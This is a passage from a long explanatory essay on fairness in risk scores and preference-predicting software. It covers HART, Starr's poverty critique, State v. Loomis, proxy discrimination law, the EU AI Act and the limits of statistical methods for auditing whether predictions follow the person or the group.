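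The overall score also does not reflect the designers' decision to make the model overestimate risk. They did this because Durham considered it much worse to call a dangerous person safe than the reverse. Of every 100 people whom the model would have rated high risk in 2013, police later arrested about 34 for a serious offence and 54 for a lesser one, and did not arrest the other 12. The 54 belonged to the moderate-risk group that Checkpoint was meant for, but their high-risk forecast would have excluded them.

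"Offence" here means an arrest. Durham reviewed the cases of three people whom HART would have rated low risk and whom police later arrested for serious offences. Police took no further action against two of them, and a court acquitted the third. The test still counted all three as dangerous errors by the model.

An address is a risky input when a model predicts arrests. Oswald and colleagues warned in a draft quoted by Big Brother Watch that police might respond to the forecasts by concentrating on high-risk postcodes. They would then arrest more people there, and the next version of the model, trained on those arrests, would rate the postcodes even riskier. Closer policing can change arrest records even when behaviour stays the same, but it does not by itself change how residents answer a preference survey.

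### Does a risk score punish poverty?

The legal scholar Sonja Starr made the best-known case against socioeconomic inputs in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, a 2014 article in the *Stanford Law Review*. Suppose two defendants have committed the same crime and have the same record, but only one has a job and a degree. A tool that counts unemployment and poor education as risk factors will give the other defendant a higher score. If the judge follows the score, that defendant will spend longer in prison partly because he is poor.

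Starr draws on *Bearden v. Georgia*, a 1983 US Supreme Court case about a man sent to prison because he couldn't pay a fine. Georgia argued that someone so short of money might turn to crime. The Court replied that imprisoning him for that reason "would be little more than punishing a person for his poverty". Defenders of risk tools can point out that Bearden was imprisoned solely because he couldn't pay, whereas a risk score combines many facts. But unemployment alone can still decide the outcome for a defendant close to the cut-off.

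Starr's other main objection is that a score describes a group and not the defendant. Critics of predicting which treatment unconscious patients would want raise the same worry about bare statistical evidence. Starr adds that a judge choosing a sentence needs to know how prison would change the defendant's behaviour. A risk score estimates only how likely he is to reoffend, and prison might make a high-risk defendant more dangerous if he loses his home and family ties there.

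Defenders of these tools usually reply that judges already consider such facts, and that a tool at least gives each fact a fixed weight. A defence lawyer will mention that her client has a steady job, and a judge may feel safer releasing someone with a permanent address. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that we can change one input to an algorithm and see whether its output changes, which we can't do with a judge. They say that this benefit depends on keeping the model and its training data available for inspection.

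Evidence from bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, partly supports this reply. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied more than 22,000 decisions by 21 magistrates on whether to release defendants without requiring cash bail. After setting aside cases that no good model could explain, they found that for 17 of the magistrates, small decision trees could reproduce at least 85% of decisions. But magistrates refused such release in 82.5% of cases, so always predicting refusal would also have done well.

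The study also found that, in similar cases, magistrates matched their own earlier decisions 76% of the time but agreed with each other only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. A single published rule would remove these differences between magistrates. However, the data mostly covered criminal history, so the study can't show how heavily magistrates weigh income or employment.

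A 2020 experiment suggests that risk assessments can change how judges treat poverty, rather than just record what judges already do. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan asked 340 US judges to sentence a fictional defendant who was either relatively poor or relatively well off. Without a risk assessment, the judges were less likely to imprison the poor defendant (46%, compared with 60% for the richer one). When they also saw a risk assessment, they were more likely to imprison the poor defendant (61%, compared with 44%). Judges may have treated poverty as a reason for leniency until the assessment presented it as a sign of danger.

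But removing the tool does not necessarily help poor defendants, because the alternative may be cash bail, which depends on wealth far more directly than a score that includes employment. Before a court-supervised reform in 2019, Harris County set bail for minor charges from a fixed schedule, and people who couldn't pay stayed in jail.

A tool without socioeconomic inputs may be the strongest answer to both sides. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an analysis of bail decisions in New York, where an algorithm could in principle have cut the number of people jailed by 42% without any increase in crime. The algorithm used age, the current charge and the criminal record, but not income or address. Even if judges already consider poverty, that is therefore a poor reason to include it in a tool.

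In 1984, Congress similarly told the commission that writes the federal sentencing guidelines to make them "entirely neutral" as to socioeconomic status, as well as race and sex. State courts can follow different rules.

### What the Loomis case decided

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's permission. Prosecutors also linked him to a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS, a commercial tool, rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned its results when sentencing him to six years in prison. In evidence to the UK Parliament in 2017, Oswald and Urwin noted that the formula, which the tool's maker kept secret, included whether a defendant had a job and how much education he had.

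Loomis argued that this denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedures. He said that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, and that the score compared him with a group instead of treating him as an individual. He also objected that COMPAS used his sex as a factor.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal. It held that he could check his answers and dispute the resulting score even though he couldn't examine the formula. The court accepted the use of sex in the formula because including it made the predictions more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in choosing the sentence.

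But the court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and judges must give other reasons for the sentence. Every report containing a score must include a warning that the formula is secret, that the score is based on group data, and that some studies have questioned whether such tools overstate the risk that minority offenders will reoffend. The report must also state whether the tool has been validated on Wisconsin's population.

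With these warnings, the court acknowledged the problem with group averages but did not solve it. A judge who reads that a score identifies a high-risk group still has to decide what it implies about the individual defendant. The court also did not rule on Starr's main argument, because Loomis did not claim that COMPAS violated the right to equal protection. The case therefore does not settle whether a sentence may depend on a defendant's job or schooling.

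### When a proxy counts as disparate treatment

American constitutional law restricts discrimination by race much more than discrimination against the poor. A government that classifies people by race must show that it has a compelling reason and that no less discriminatory method would do. In *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), the Supreme Court declined to give poor people similar protection, so a law that disadvantages them usually needs only a rational justification. *Bearden* is one of a few exceptions in criminal justice. A sentencing tool may well be allowed to add points for unemployment, although openly adding points for being Black would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

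Accuracy does not justify using race to make predictions, just as it does not justify striking Black jurors under *Batson*. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), a psychologist had testified at a Black man's trial that race was associated with future violence. The Supreme Court ruled for the defendant, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "our law punishes people for what they do, not who they are". Courts have not extended this principle to age, sex and postcode, although a literal reading would exclude them too.

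Using a neutral feature to target a racial group is also disparate treatment. In the 1950s, Alabama redrew the boundary of Tuskegee from a square into a 28-sided figure, which removed all but four or five of the city's roughly 400 Black voters and no white voters. In *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), the Supreme Court held that these facts, if proved, would make the change unconstitutional, although the law mentioned only geography. A police force that chose postcodes because they would single out Black suspects would also be using geography to target a racial group.

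Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a policy does not violate the Constitution merely because it affects one race more than another. The Supreme Court later explained that officials must have acted at least partly "because of" the effect on a group, and that knowing about the effect is not sufficient. Virginia's bail tool, for example, takes employment into account. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) found that 35.3% of Black defendants in one county were unemployed, compared with 28.6% of white defendants. Counting unemployment will therefore tend to raise Black defendants' scores, but this doesn't show that anyone chose the input for that reason.

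Removing employment would not have closed the racial gap either. The tool recommended detention for 19.1% of Black defendants and 7.0% of white defendants, a difference of 12.1 percentage points. Even if unemployment always changed the recommendation from release to detention, the 6.7-point difference in unemployment could explain only about half of the gap. Black defendants also had almost twice as many previous violent arrests on average, which probably contributed more to the gap.

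Judges detained far more people than the tool recommended. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues estimate that, among defendants who would neither have reoffended nor missed court, judges detained 51.4% of those who were Black and 39.7% of those who were white. The records did not show what defendants did after their first arrest, so the researchers inferred it from a statistical model that treated the tool's recommendation and the judge's decision as imperfect signs of how each person would have behaved. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

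The hardest legal question concerns a model that reconstructs race from other inputs without anyone asking it to. Let x be the permitted inputs, s a person's race and f a rule that uses both. If the inputs determine race exactly, so that s = g(x), then

f(x, s) = f(x, g(x))

The right-hand side contains only x, so a model that never receives race can make exactly the same decisions as one that does. Real inputs rarely determine race exactly, but the closer they come to doing so, the less it matters whether the model also receives race.

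Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found something similar in practice. They trained neural networks to judge photographs of faces, for instance by whether the person was smiling, and penalised the networks for giving two groups, such as men and women, different rates of positive answers. The networks did not receive a person's sex when making a decision. Yet the more heavily the researchers penalised unequal rates, the more accurately they could infer the protected attribute from the networks' internal calculations. This happened in 71 of 72 experiments, and in one the accuracy for sex reached 98%.

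The researchers could also identify people who would have received a positive answer if they had appeared to be the other sex. They argue that this is disparate treatment and is probably unlawful in many US settings, even when the aim is to reduce inequality. Their experiments are good evidence that hiding an attribute from a model does not stop it from using that attribute. They are weaker evidence about bail or policing, because a photograph reveals sex much more clearly than a postcode and a job reveal race.

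Courts have not settled how the rule on intent applies to such a model. A model has no motives, so a judge would have to examine the motives of the people who built it. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, which scores each person, from the trainer, the procedure that produces the screener from data. Developers choose the trainer's data, its permitted inputs and the outcome it predicts, and records of those choices could show whether they wanted a substitute for race. Knowledge alone doesn't prove intent, but a developer who keeps using a model after discovering that it has reconstructed race is in a weaker position than one who never knew, which gives developers a reason not to check.

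Another test is whether a feature predicts the outcome within each group. In the legal-aid example, the postcode helped only by revealing a client's group. If unemployment predicts missed hearings equally well among Black and white defendants, it carries information beyond race. That would make it harder to call unemployment a proxy for race, but it would not answer the complaint that using it punishes poverty.

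### The rules in late 2026

Disparate impact law could apply to tools that burden one race, even without proof of intent to discriminate, but the US federal government has largely stopped using it. In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money, including many police forces and courts. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already barred private citizens from suing under those regulations, so they had relied on the government to enforce them. The 2026 changes to the rules on credit, employment and schools follow the same policy.

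Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and states can add further protections. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants challenge charges and sentences using statistics on racial disparities, without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. A defendant's options therefore depend heavily on the state where he is arrested.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Its preamble gives examples of characteristics that should not be the only basis for such a prediction, including nationality, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car, and Mosaic-style segments would be another example.

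The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The ban does not cover systems that help a person assess a suspect's involvement in a crime when verifiable facts already link the suspect to it. Tools that combine a profile with other evidence to predict reoffending can fall into the Act's "high-risk" category, which requires testing, documentation and human oversight. HART relied mainly on criminal records and advised a custody officer, so a similar tool in the EU would probably be high-risk rather than banned. The ban also generally does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen, even though they can direct more police to poor neighbourhoods.

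AI that helps judges research or apply the law is also high-risk, as is AI used similarly in mediation and other alternative dispute resolution. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for these uses. A system that recommended a settlement by applying tenancy law to a dispute could be high-risk, but one that only predicted from a tenant's income and postcode whether she would prefer mediation might not be, because it would not be applying the law to her case.

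## Testing whether predictions follow the person or the group

Later arrests can test a risk score, but an audit of a preference model has to begin by asking people what they want.

Suppose the legal-aid office buys software that predicts from a client's file whether she would choose mediation or a hearing. The file contains her group, age, income, postcode and notes from her first interview. As before, 60% of group A and 40% of group B want mediation. An auditor has to find out whether the predictions reflect what each client wants or just what clients like her usually want.

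### Collecting answers to test against

The auditor should start with a random sample of clients whose wishes nobody has recorded. Testing only on people who returned a questionnaire could hide the problem, because they may differ from those who didn't. Telephoning people is slower, but with 400 answers the auditor could estimate the software's accuracy to within about five percentage points, compared with about ten for 100 answers.

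Some clients will never answer the phone. If 320 of the 400 answer and the software is right about 208 of them, its accuracy is 65% among the people reached. Its accuracy among all 400 could be from 52% to 72%, depending on how many of the other 80 it is right about, and the auditor should report that range as well.

Clients should answer before they see a prediction, since some would go along with it. Asking a few of them again later shows how stable their answers are, and this stability can differ between groups. In *Fairness in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), people whose parents had not been to college changed their answer about euthanasia an average of 1.11 times across survey waves, compared with 0.67 times for other people. Testing a model against old answers would therefore make it look worse for some groups than it is.

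The auditor should also decide in advance how large an improvement would matter. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* treated a change of up to two percentage points as negligible, but set that margin after the main results were known, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

### Comparing the software with simpler guesses

An accuracy of 65% means little until the auditor knows how well other methods do on the same clients. The comparison should include:

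- always guessing the most common answer, which is right 50% of the time here
- the same software without the client's profile
- a simple model that uses only demographics, which is right 60% of the time if it knows only the group
- a model that uses only the client's own earlier answers, where the office has any.

Researchers often leave out some of these comparisons. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) compares prompts containing a profile with identical prompts without one, which is a good test. It also uses random guessing as a baseline, but that is a weak test when most people give the same answer. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out that some earlier studies found gains from demographics without comparing their models to one given only the identity of the person answering. Such studies can't show whether demographics add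 anything to a person's own record.

A crude rule can sometimes beat every model. In the next-location study, language models ranked 100 places by how likely a resident of Shenzhen was to go there next. The main model's first choice was right 18.5% of the time, while always choosing the farthest place was right 61.6% of the time. The rule worked because the researchers had filled the list with places near the person and then added the true destination, which was often farther away. When they filled the list with popular places instead, the rule was right only 0.2% of the time, and the model's accuracy on a sample of 300 people rose from 21.7% to 64.3%. An audit should therefore give the model the options that people face in practice.

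### Accuracy, calibration and the direction of errors

The auditor should then break the results down by group. Many models give a probability as well as a guess, and a model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Of all the clients to whom it gives a 70% chance of wanting mediation, about 70% should want it. To be calibrated for each group, it has to satisfy

P(wants mediation | score = p, group = g) = p

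for every score p and group g. Suppose the software gives a score of 70% to 100 clients from A and 100 from B, and 140 of the 200 want mediation. It looks perfectly calibrated. But if 80 of those 140 are from A and 60 are from B, the score is ten points too low for A and ten points too high for B. If the office sends all 200 to mediation, it will disappoint 20 clients from A and 40 from B.

A model can even be calibrated for every group and wrong for every combination of groups. Suppose the software gives 400 clients a score of 50%, and there are 100 clients in each of the four central cells of this table, which shows how many really want mediation:

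| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 40 and over | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| All ages | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The score is right on average for women, men, younger clients and older clients, but it is off by 20 points for each combination of sex and age. Detecting these errors takes a large sample, because even with 100 people in each combination the margin of error is about nine points.

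Calibration does not show that a model's predictions follow the person rather than the group. If 60% of clients in group A and 40% in group B prefer a given option, a model that gives every client their group's rate as a score is perfectly calibrated for both groups, even though it ignores everything else in the client's file.

The auditor should check which option the software wrongly predicts for each group, and whether it exaggerates or shrinks the differences between groups. Recent studies of language models seem to disagree about which is more common, exaggerating or shrinking. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers.

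Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found the opposite. They gave language models eight of a person's answers to a US survey, with or without the person's demographic record, and had them predict other answers. They tested 11 models on two surveys, one about economic inequality and one about national identity. Even with the record, the median model predicted differences between groups only about a fifth as large as the real ones. Some predicted differences were also reversed. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the 11 models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say this.

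Both findings can be true because they rest on different measures. Suppose that on a 10-point scale, members of one group average 6 and members of another average 5, with wide disagreement inside each group. If a model answers 5.4 for everyone in the first group and 5.2 for everyone in the second, it has shrunk the gap to a fifth of its real size, yet group membership explains all the variation in its answers. An auditor who reported only one of these figures would conclude either that the model understates the difference between the groups or that it stereotypes their members. The method of collecting answers also affects the results. Wang and colleagues used the probability that a model gave to each answer, and they note that drawing a single answer per person can make a common attitude look nearly unanimous.

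### People who disagree with their group

Errors also fall unevenly within a group. In A, the office's rule of following the majority is right for the 60% of clients who want mediation and wrong for everyone who wants a hearing. The auditor should report the accuracy for each of these two sets of clients, then add the two rates together. Any method that uses only the group label scores a total of 100%. Always guessing mediation scores 100% and 0%, tossing a coin scores 50% and 50%, and guessing mediation for a random 60% of clients scores 60% and 40%. If the software is right about 85% of the clients who agree with their group's majority and 30% of those who don't, the total is 115%, so it uses some information beyond the label, but it is still wrong about 70% of the clients who disagree with the majority.

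This check is easier to interpret than Zhong and colleagues' homogenisation rate, which also rises when a model simply lacks information about the individual.

Language models given only a person's demographics may be bad at predicting when that person will disagree with the majority. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) tested this for views of offensive texts. With a demographic prompt alone, the models predicted no disagreement in the vast majority of cases. They did better than chance when they reasoned before answering.

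Dissent can also be more common in some groups. In *Fairness in Opinion Dynamics*, 39.3% of people from religious minorities held the less popular view on euthanasia, compared with 20.7% of the religious majority. A model that always predicted the popular view would be wrong about the minorities almost twice as often.

### Removing, swapping and shuffling

So far the auditor has looked only at results. To find out what the software relies on, she has to change the file and see how the predictions change.

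| Test | What the auditor does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Deletes the attribute for everyone, retraining the model if possible | What the attribute adds to the other inputs |
| Swap | Changes one attribute, such as A to B, and leaves the rest of the file alone | How strongly the model reacts to that attribute |
| Shuffle | Gives each client another client's attributes, chosen at random | How much the model depends on having the right person's attributes |

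For each test, the auditor should record how many predictions change and whether they become more or less accurate. Removing attributes can miss a lot if it is the only test. When Murthy and colleagues dropped race and gender from their mock-jury models, accuracy didn't change. This shows that the models could be as accurate without those attributes, but not whether a model that had them would use them.

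The next-location study used both removal and shuffling. Its researchers had phone location data for 5,000 people, along with each person's age band, gender, occupation and income. For 800 of them, they compared the language model's predictions under three conditions:

| Attributes given to the model | First choice correct |
|---|---|
| None | 19.8% |
| The person's own | 20.4% |
| Another person's | 15.0% |

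Giving the model a person's correct attributes improved its predictions by 0.6 points over giving none, which could easily be chance. Giving it another person's attributes made the predictions 4.8 points worse than giving none. The model was clearly using the attributes, but the correct ones brought no detectable benefit. Someone who ran only the shuffle test would see a 5.4-point drop when another person's attributes replaced the correct ones, and might conclude that the correct ones were valuable.

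The drop may partly reflect contradictions between the shuffled attributes and the person's movements, such as a retired person's profile attached to an office worker's commute. But real records also contain mistakes, and if more than about one profile in nine belonged to the wrong person, the expected loss would outweigh the 0.6-point gain, even if that gain were real.

A person's own history was far more useful than their attributes. In the full test of 1,000 people, the language model's accuracy without attributes rose from 5.6% with no earlier days of movement data to 18.5% with six days. The researchers also trained a conventional ranking model, which was right 34.8% of the time without attributes, 33.8% with correct ones and 34.0% with another person's. So the problem was probably not just that the language model failed to use helpful information. The study covers only one city, one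 week and four coarse attributes, and it tests predictions of behaviour rather than preferences.

Other language models' answers barely change with the profile. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a person's entire demographic identity moved the model's answers by less than 2% of their error. An estimate that was off by 20 points, for example, would move by less than 0.4 points. An auditor can't assume that one model relies on demographics as much as another does.

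In their most direct test of whether a model follows the person or the group, Wang and colleagues kept each person's eight survey answers but attached someone else's demographic record. In reality, people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. In the median model's predictions, this gap was 51 points when the researchers sorted people by the income in the prompt, but 2 points when they sorted them by their real incomes.

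In the survey on economic inequality, the median model reproduced 36% of real group differences when its predictions were sorted by the label in the prompt, and 12% when they were sorted by people's real attributes. Companies that sell synthetic survey respondents often test whether the respondents reproduce known differences between groups. A model can pass much of that test by relying on the label instead of other information about the person.

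The predictions of a statistical model trained on real answers to the same questions also followed the labels, but they reproduced 27% of the differences when sorted by real attributes. The eight answers therefore contained more information about each person than the language models used. A survey organisation can run the regrouping test on questions it has already asked, before trusting a model with new ones.

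### When other features still carry the attribute

Swapping one attribute is popular because it needs only the finished model, but it can give false reassurance. Suppose the office's software ignores the group label and relies on postcodes, as in the earlier example. It would still send 80% of group A and 20% of group B to mediation. But changing A to B in a client's file would not change the software's recommendation, so the auditor might conclude that group membership has no effect.

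Changing the gender field in a person's record can leave information about gender in other fields. *FlipTest* (2019) criticises simple swaps for this reason, and *Prediction Sensitivity* (2022) gives job category as an example. Movement data can likewise carry information about income. In the next-location study, a classifier using only people's movements could pick out the higher earner from a pair, one above and one below the median income, about 71% of the time.

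Correcting the decisions that a swap test flags won't necessarily remove a disparity either. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) made such corrections on a standard dataset of adults' incomes. The ratio between the two sexes' rates of favourable decisions, which would be 1 if the rates were equal, rose from 0.078 to 0.449. That was still well below the common benchmark of 0.8, because education and hours worked still carried information about sex.

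Swaps can also cause false alarms. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out that shuffling pregnancy status in data that also include gender produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model's prediction for one depends on how it extrapolates. In their simulations, random forests and neural networks made two highly correlated features look more important than others with the same influence. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that a feature with no influence of its own can look important, however large the test set, if it is correlated with others.

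Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the feature and retraining the model, or shuffling the feature only among people who are otherwise similar. For example, the auditor could exchange group labels between clients of the same age and income in the same part of the city. According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), this second method can greatly understate the importance of correlated features, because it measures only what a feature adds to the others. That makes it suitable for deciding whether the office needs to collect the group label, but not whether the software treats the groups differently, since the software may be using postcode as a proxy for the label. To find that out, the auditor has to compare real clients from each group who want the same thing.

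### A name, a statement or a conversation

A chat assistant may learn a user's group only from a name, a remark such as "I'm 62", or the way the person writes. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* compared six ways of signalling a user's age, gender or race to seven language models. Four of them put a name or a direct statement in either the user's message or the system prompt (the background instructions a company gives a model). The other two supplied an earlier conversation written by a real person or by a language model. The researchers then asked the models for help with eight tasks, including medical and legal advice, salary recommendations and judging who was at fault in a dispute.

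Eight tasks and three traits make 24 combinations in which a model's answers could differ between groups. The number with statistically significant differences depended heavily on the cue used to signal the trait. There was one when the cue was a name in the system prompt, 20 when the user stated the trait directly, and nine when the cue came from conversations written by real people, which the researchers consider closest to ordinary use. Another cue revealed exactly the same differences in only two of those nine combinations.

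The direction of the difference between groups sometimes changed too. When models judged disputes, an earlier conversation often led to lower accuracy for White users than for Black users, while a direct statement of race had the opposite effect. A company could truthfully report that its assistant treats groups alike, favours one group or favours another, depending on which cue it tested.

Yet average answers under the six cues were highly correlated, at 0.91 to 0.96. This probably reflects differences between questions more than between users. If a model recommends seeing a doctor for chest pain but not for a mild cold under every cue, the correlation will be high even if women get different advice from men under some cues and not others.

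An audit should therefore use more than one of the cues that the product will receive. Finding no differences with names alone is weak evidence that a model treats people alike, since it may not have connected the name with a group. The audit should report results for each cue separately, because an average could hide opposite effects. Real conversations deserve the most weight, but they need careful matching. The researchers used only five conversations per group and did not control their topics, so some differences may have come from what people discussed. They also tested one trait at a time, so the study can't show how a model treats people with a combination of traits, such as older Black women.

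### What to do when the model fails

If the software does no better than the group label, the obvious remedy is to ask the client a few questions, because the answers can make most demographic information redundant. When the models in Wang and colleagues' study already had eight of a person's answers, adding 15 demographic facts reduced the median model's prediction error by only 3% in one survey and 1% in the other.

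Accuracy also depends on the method used to make predictions from those answers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used data from 132 people who each made 40 choices about which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. For each person, the researchers fitted two simple models to 20 choices and predicted the other 20. A decision tree was right 76.6% of the time and a small neural network 82.4%. Eight language models given the same 20 choices in their prompts were right only 51% to 64% of the time, and four of them were less accurate than they had been without any examples.

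Some of the simple models' success came from predicting what most people would choose. In a separate test, Dickerson and colleagues trained a decision tree and a neural network on everyone's choices together, without identifying who had made them. The decision tree was right 77.6% of the time and the neural network 76.6%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of choices, but it suggests that the personal neural network learned something about individuals, which added perhaps six percentage points to its accuracy, and that the personal decision tree did not. The language models, several of which date from 2024, failed to match even the general pattern of choices.

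These results also depend on the questions being similar. Someone's twenty choices between kidney patients help predict the twenty-first, but they may be little help in predicting whether the same person wants a ventilator. A single direct question about the decision is usually better, and the office could ask every client one in her first interview.

When nobody can ask a patient what she wants, a range is better than a single guess. Doctors treating the woman in a coma could learn that between 55% and 80% of people like her would refuse a ventilator, instead of seeing only the word "refuse". The auditor can test these ranges. If they are given with 90% confidence, about nine in ten should contain the true share, in small groups as well as large ones. But even a very narrow range describes the group rather than the woman herself. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025)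 found that a small amount of human data could correct estimates for a population while individual predictions remained poor.

A model can also abstain and leave the decision to someone else, but it has to abstain in the right cases. When Dickerson and colleagues let models flip a coin between the two kidney patients, most models rarely did so, although people often did. After further training on human choices, models chose the coin more often, but over 60% of the times they chose it, the person had chosen a patient. They also missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had chosen the coin.

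Abstaining whenever a prediction is uncertain can also fail the people it seems designed to help. Suppose the office's software relies on the group label and the receptionist's notes, which are right 80% of the time. The office telephones a client whenever the software's confidence is below 80%. Of 100 clients in group A, 56 have a note saying "mediation". The software's confidence for them is 86%, so the office sends them to mediation without calling. Its confidence for the 44 whose notes say "hearing" is 73%, so the office calls them all.

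This reduces the number of mistakes from 20 to 8. But the 12 clients it helps all wanted mediation, like most of their group. The 8 remaining mistakes all affect clients who wanted a hearing, and the office would have made the same mistakes without the calls. The office never calls these clients, because their notes are wrong but agree with the group average, so the software is confident. To find them, the office would have to call some of the clients the software is confident about. Calling a few at random each month would catch only some of these mistakes, but it would also give the auditor new answers to test against.

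## Testing for unequal treatment when race or sex is not recorded

When the legal-aid office deletes the group label and decides by postcode, it sends 80% of group A and 20% of group B to mediation. Its files no longer record who belongs to each group, so an auditor can't measure the 60-percentage-point gap.

Many lenders lack data on race because of the law. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explained that US companies offering credit cards and car loans had to show that they did not discriminate by race, yet could only invite applicants to volunteer their race for compliance checks. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts the collection of data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, religion or political opinions (Wang, Yin and colleagues, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, 2025).

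### Estimating race from a surname and an address

American auditors often fill the gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method from the RAND Corporation. It starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has a given surname, then uses Bayes' rule to update it with census data on where each group lives:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Take a loan applicant called Carter, with invented figures and only two racial groups:

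1. Of all the people called Carter, 60% are White and 40% are Black.
2. Her neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 10,000 White Americans and 6 in every 10,000 Black Americans.
3. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for Black.
4. Dividing each by their total, 3.0, gives a 20% chance that she is White and an 80% chance that she is Black.

The calculation assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. It also works poorly for people who changed their surname after marrying someone of another race, according to *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025).

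The auditor can then label Carter as Black because 80% is above some cut-off, or count her as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a White one, and this choice matters a great deal.

The CFPB used BISG to estimate borrowers' race in a car loan case that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank, as Kallus, Mao and Zhou recount in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019). Critics questioned the method, partly because researchers had estimated race in mortgage data, where applicants report it, and found that the estimates exaggerated racial gaps.

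### The same error rate, three different gaps

Suppose the office has 100 clients in each group, and the auditor guesses the wrong group for a fifth of the clients in each, with errors unrelated to how the office treated them. The clients she labels A then include 80 who belong to A, of whom 64 went to mediation, and 20 who belong to B, of whom 4 did. She finds that 68% of the clients she labels A went to mediation and, by the same arithmetic, 32% of those she labels B. She therefore measures a gap of 36 percentage points, when the true gap is 60.

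In general, when mistakes are unrelated to treatment,

measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of people labelled A who really belong to A, and b is the same for B. Here the multiplier is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. An auditor who knows a and b can divide 36 by 0.6 and recover the true gap.

Labelling errors in real audits are harder to correct for, because income and address affect both the auditor's guess about a client's group and the office's decision. Suppose 80% of group A live in the north of the city and 80% of group B live in the south. If the auditor labels everyone in the north A and everyone in the south B, she again mislabels a fifth of each group. But the office also decides by postcode, sending clients in the north to mediation and those in the south to a hearing, so she reports a gap of 100 points when the true gap is 60.

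The auditor's labels can also understate the true gap. Suppose the office ignores postcodes, and a member of staff sends everyone he recognises as belonging to A to mediation and everyone else to a hearing. The true gap is now 100 points, but the auditor's labels show a gap of 60.

She could use probabilities as weights instead of assigning labels. Each northerner would then count as 0.8 of a member of A and 0.2 of a member of B. The table compares the two methods.

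| How the office decides | True gap | Gap using labels | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| By postcode | 60 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| By the client's group | 100 points | 60 points | 36 points |

Weights give exactly the right answer when the office decides by postcode, but they miss almost two thirds of the gap when the member of staff discriminates between neighbours. Chen and colleagues derived a formula for this error:

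weighted rate − true rate = −E[Cov(G, Y | Z)] / P(G = 1)

G is 1 for members of the group, Y is 1 for people sent to mediation, and Z is the proxy, here the postcode. The covariance shows whether group members are more likely to get mediation than other people with the same postcode. If the office decides by postcode, the covariance is zero. If the member of staff sorts clients by group, the covariance is 0.16 in both halves of the city, so the estimated rate for A is too low by 0.16 / 0.5, or 32 percentage points.

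Both methods can also exaggerate a gap. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a lender approves more people in a rich neighbourhood than in a poor one, but within each neighbourhood it slightly favours the disadvantaged group. The true gap in approvals is 10 points. Using labels based on neighbourhood gives an estimate of 46 points, and using weights would give about 18.

The researchers then used about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. These recorded applicants' race, but the researchers also guessed it from the census tract (a small area used in the census). Using labels overstated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while using weights understated them. The labels missed many Black applicants outside mostly Black tracts, who had higher approval rates than Black applicants in those tracts.

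Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. A low cut-off isn't reliable either, because its smaller error came from two opposite biases that happened to offset each other in these data.

Auditing software should be easier than auditing people. If a program's decision depends only on recorded inputs, and the auditor uses all of those inputs to estimate group membership, people with the same inputs get the same decision and the covariance is zero. But it is hard to find another dataset that contains both race and the same inputs. Census tables cover surnames and addresses, but not inputs such as a receptionist's notes about a tenant.

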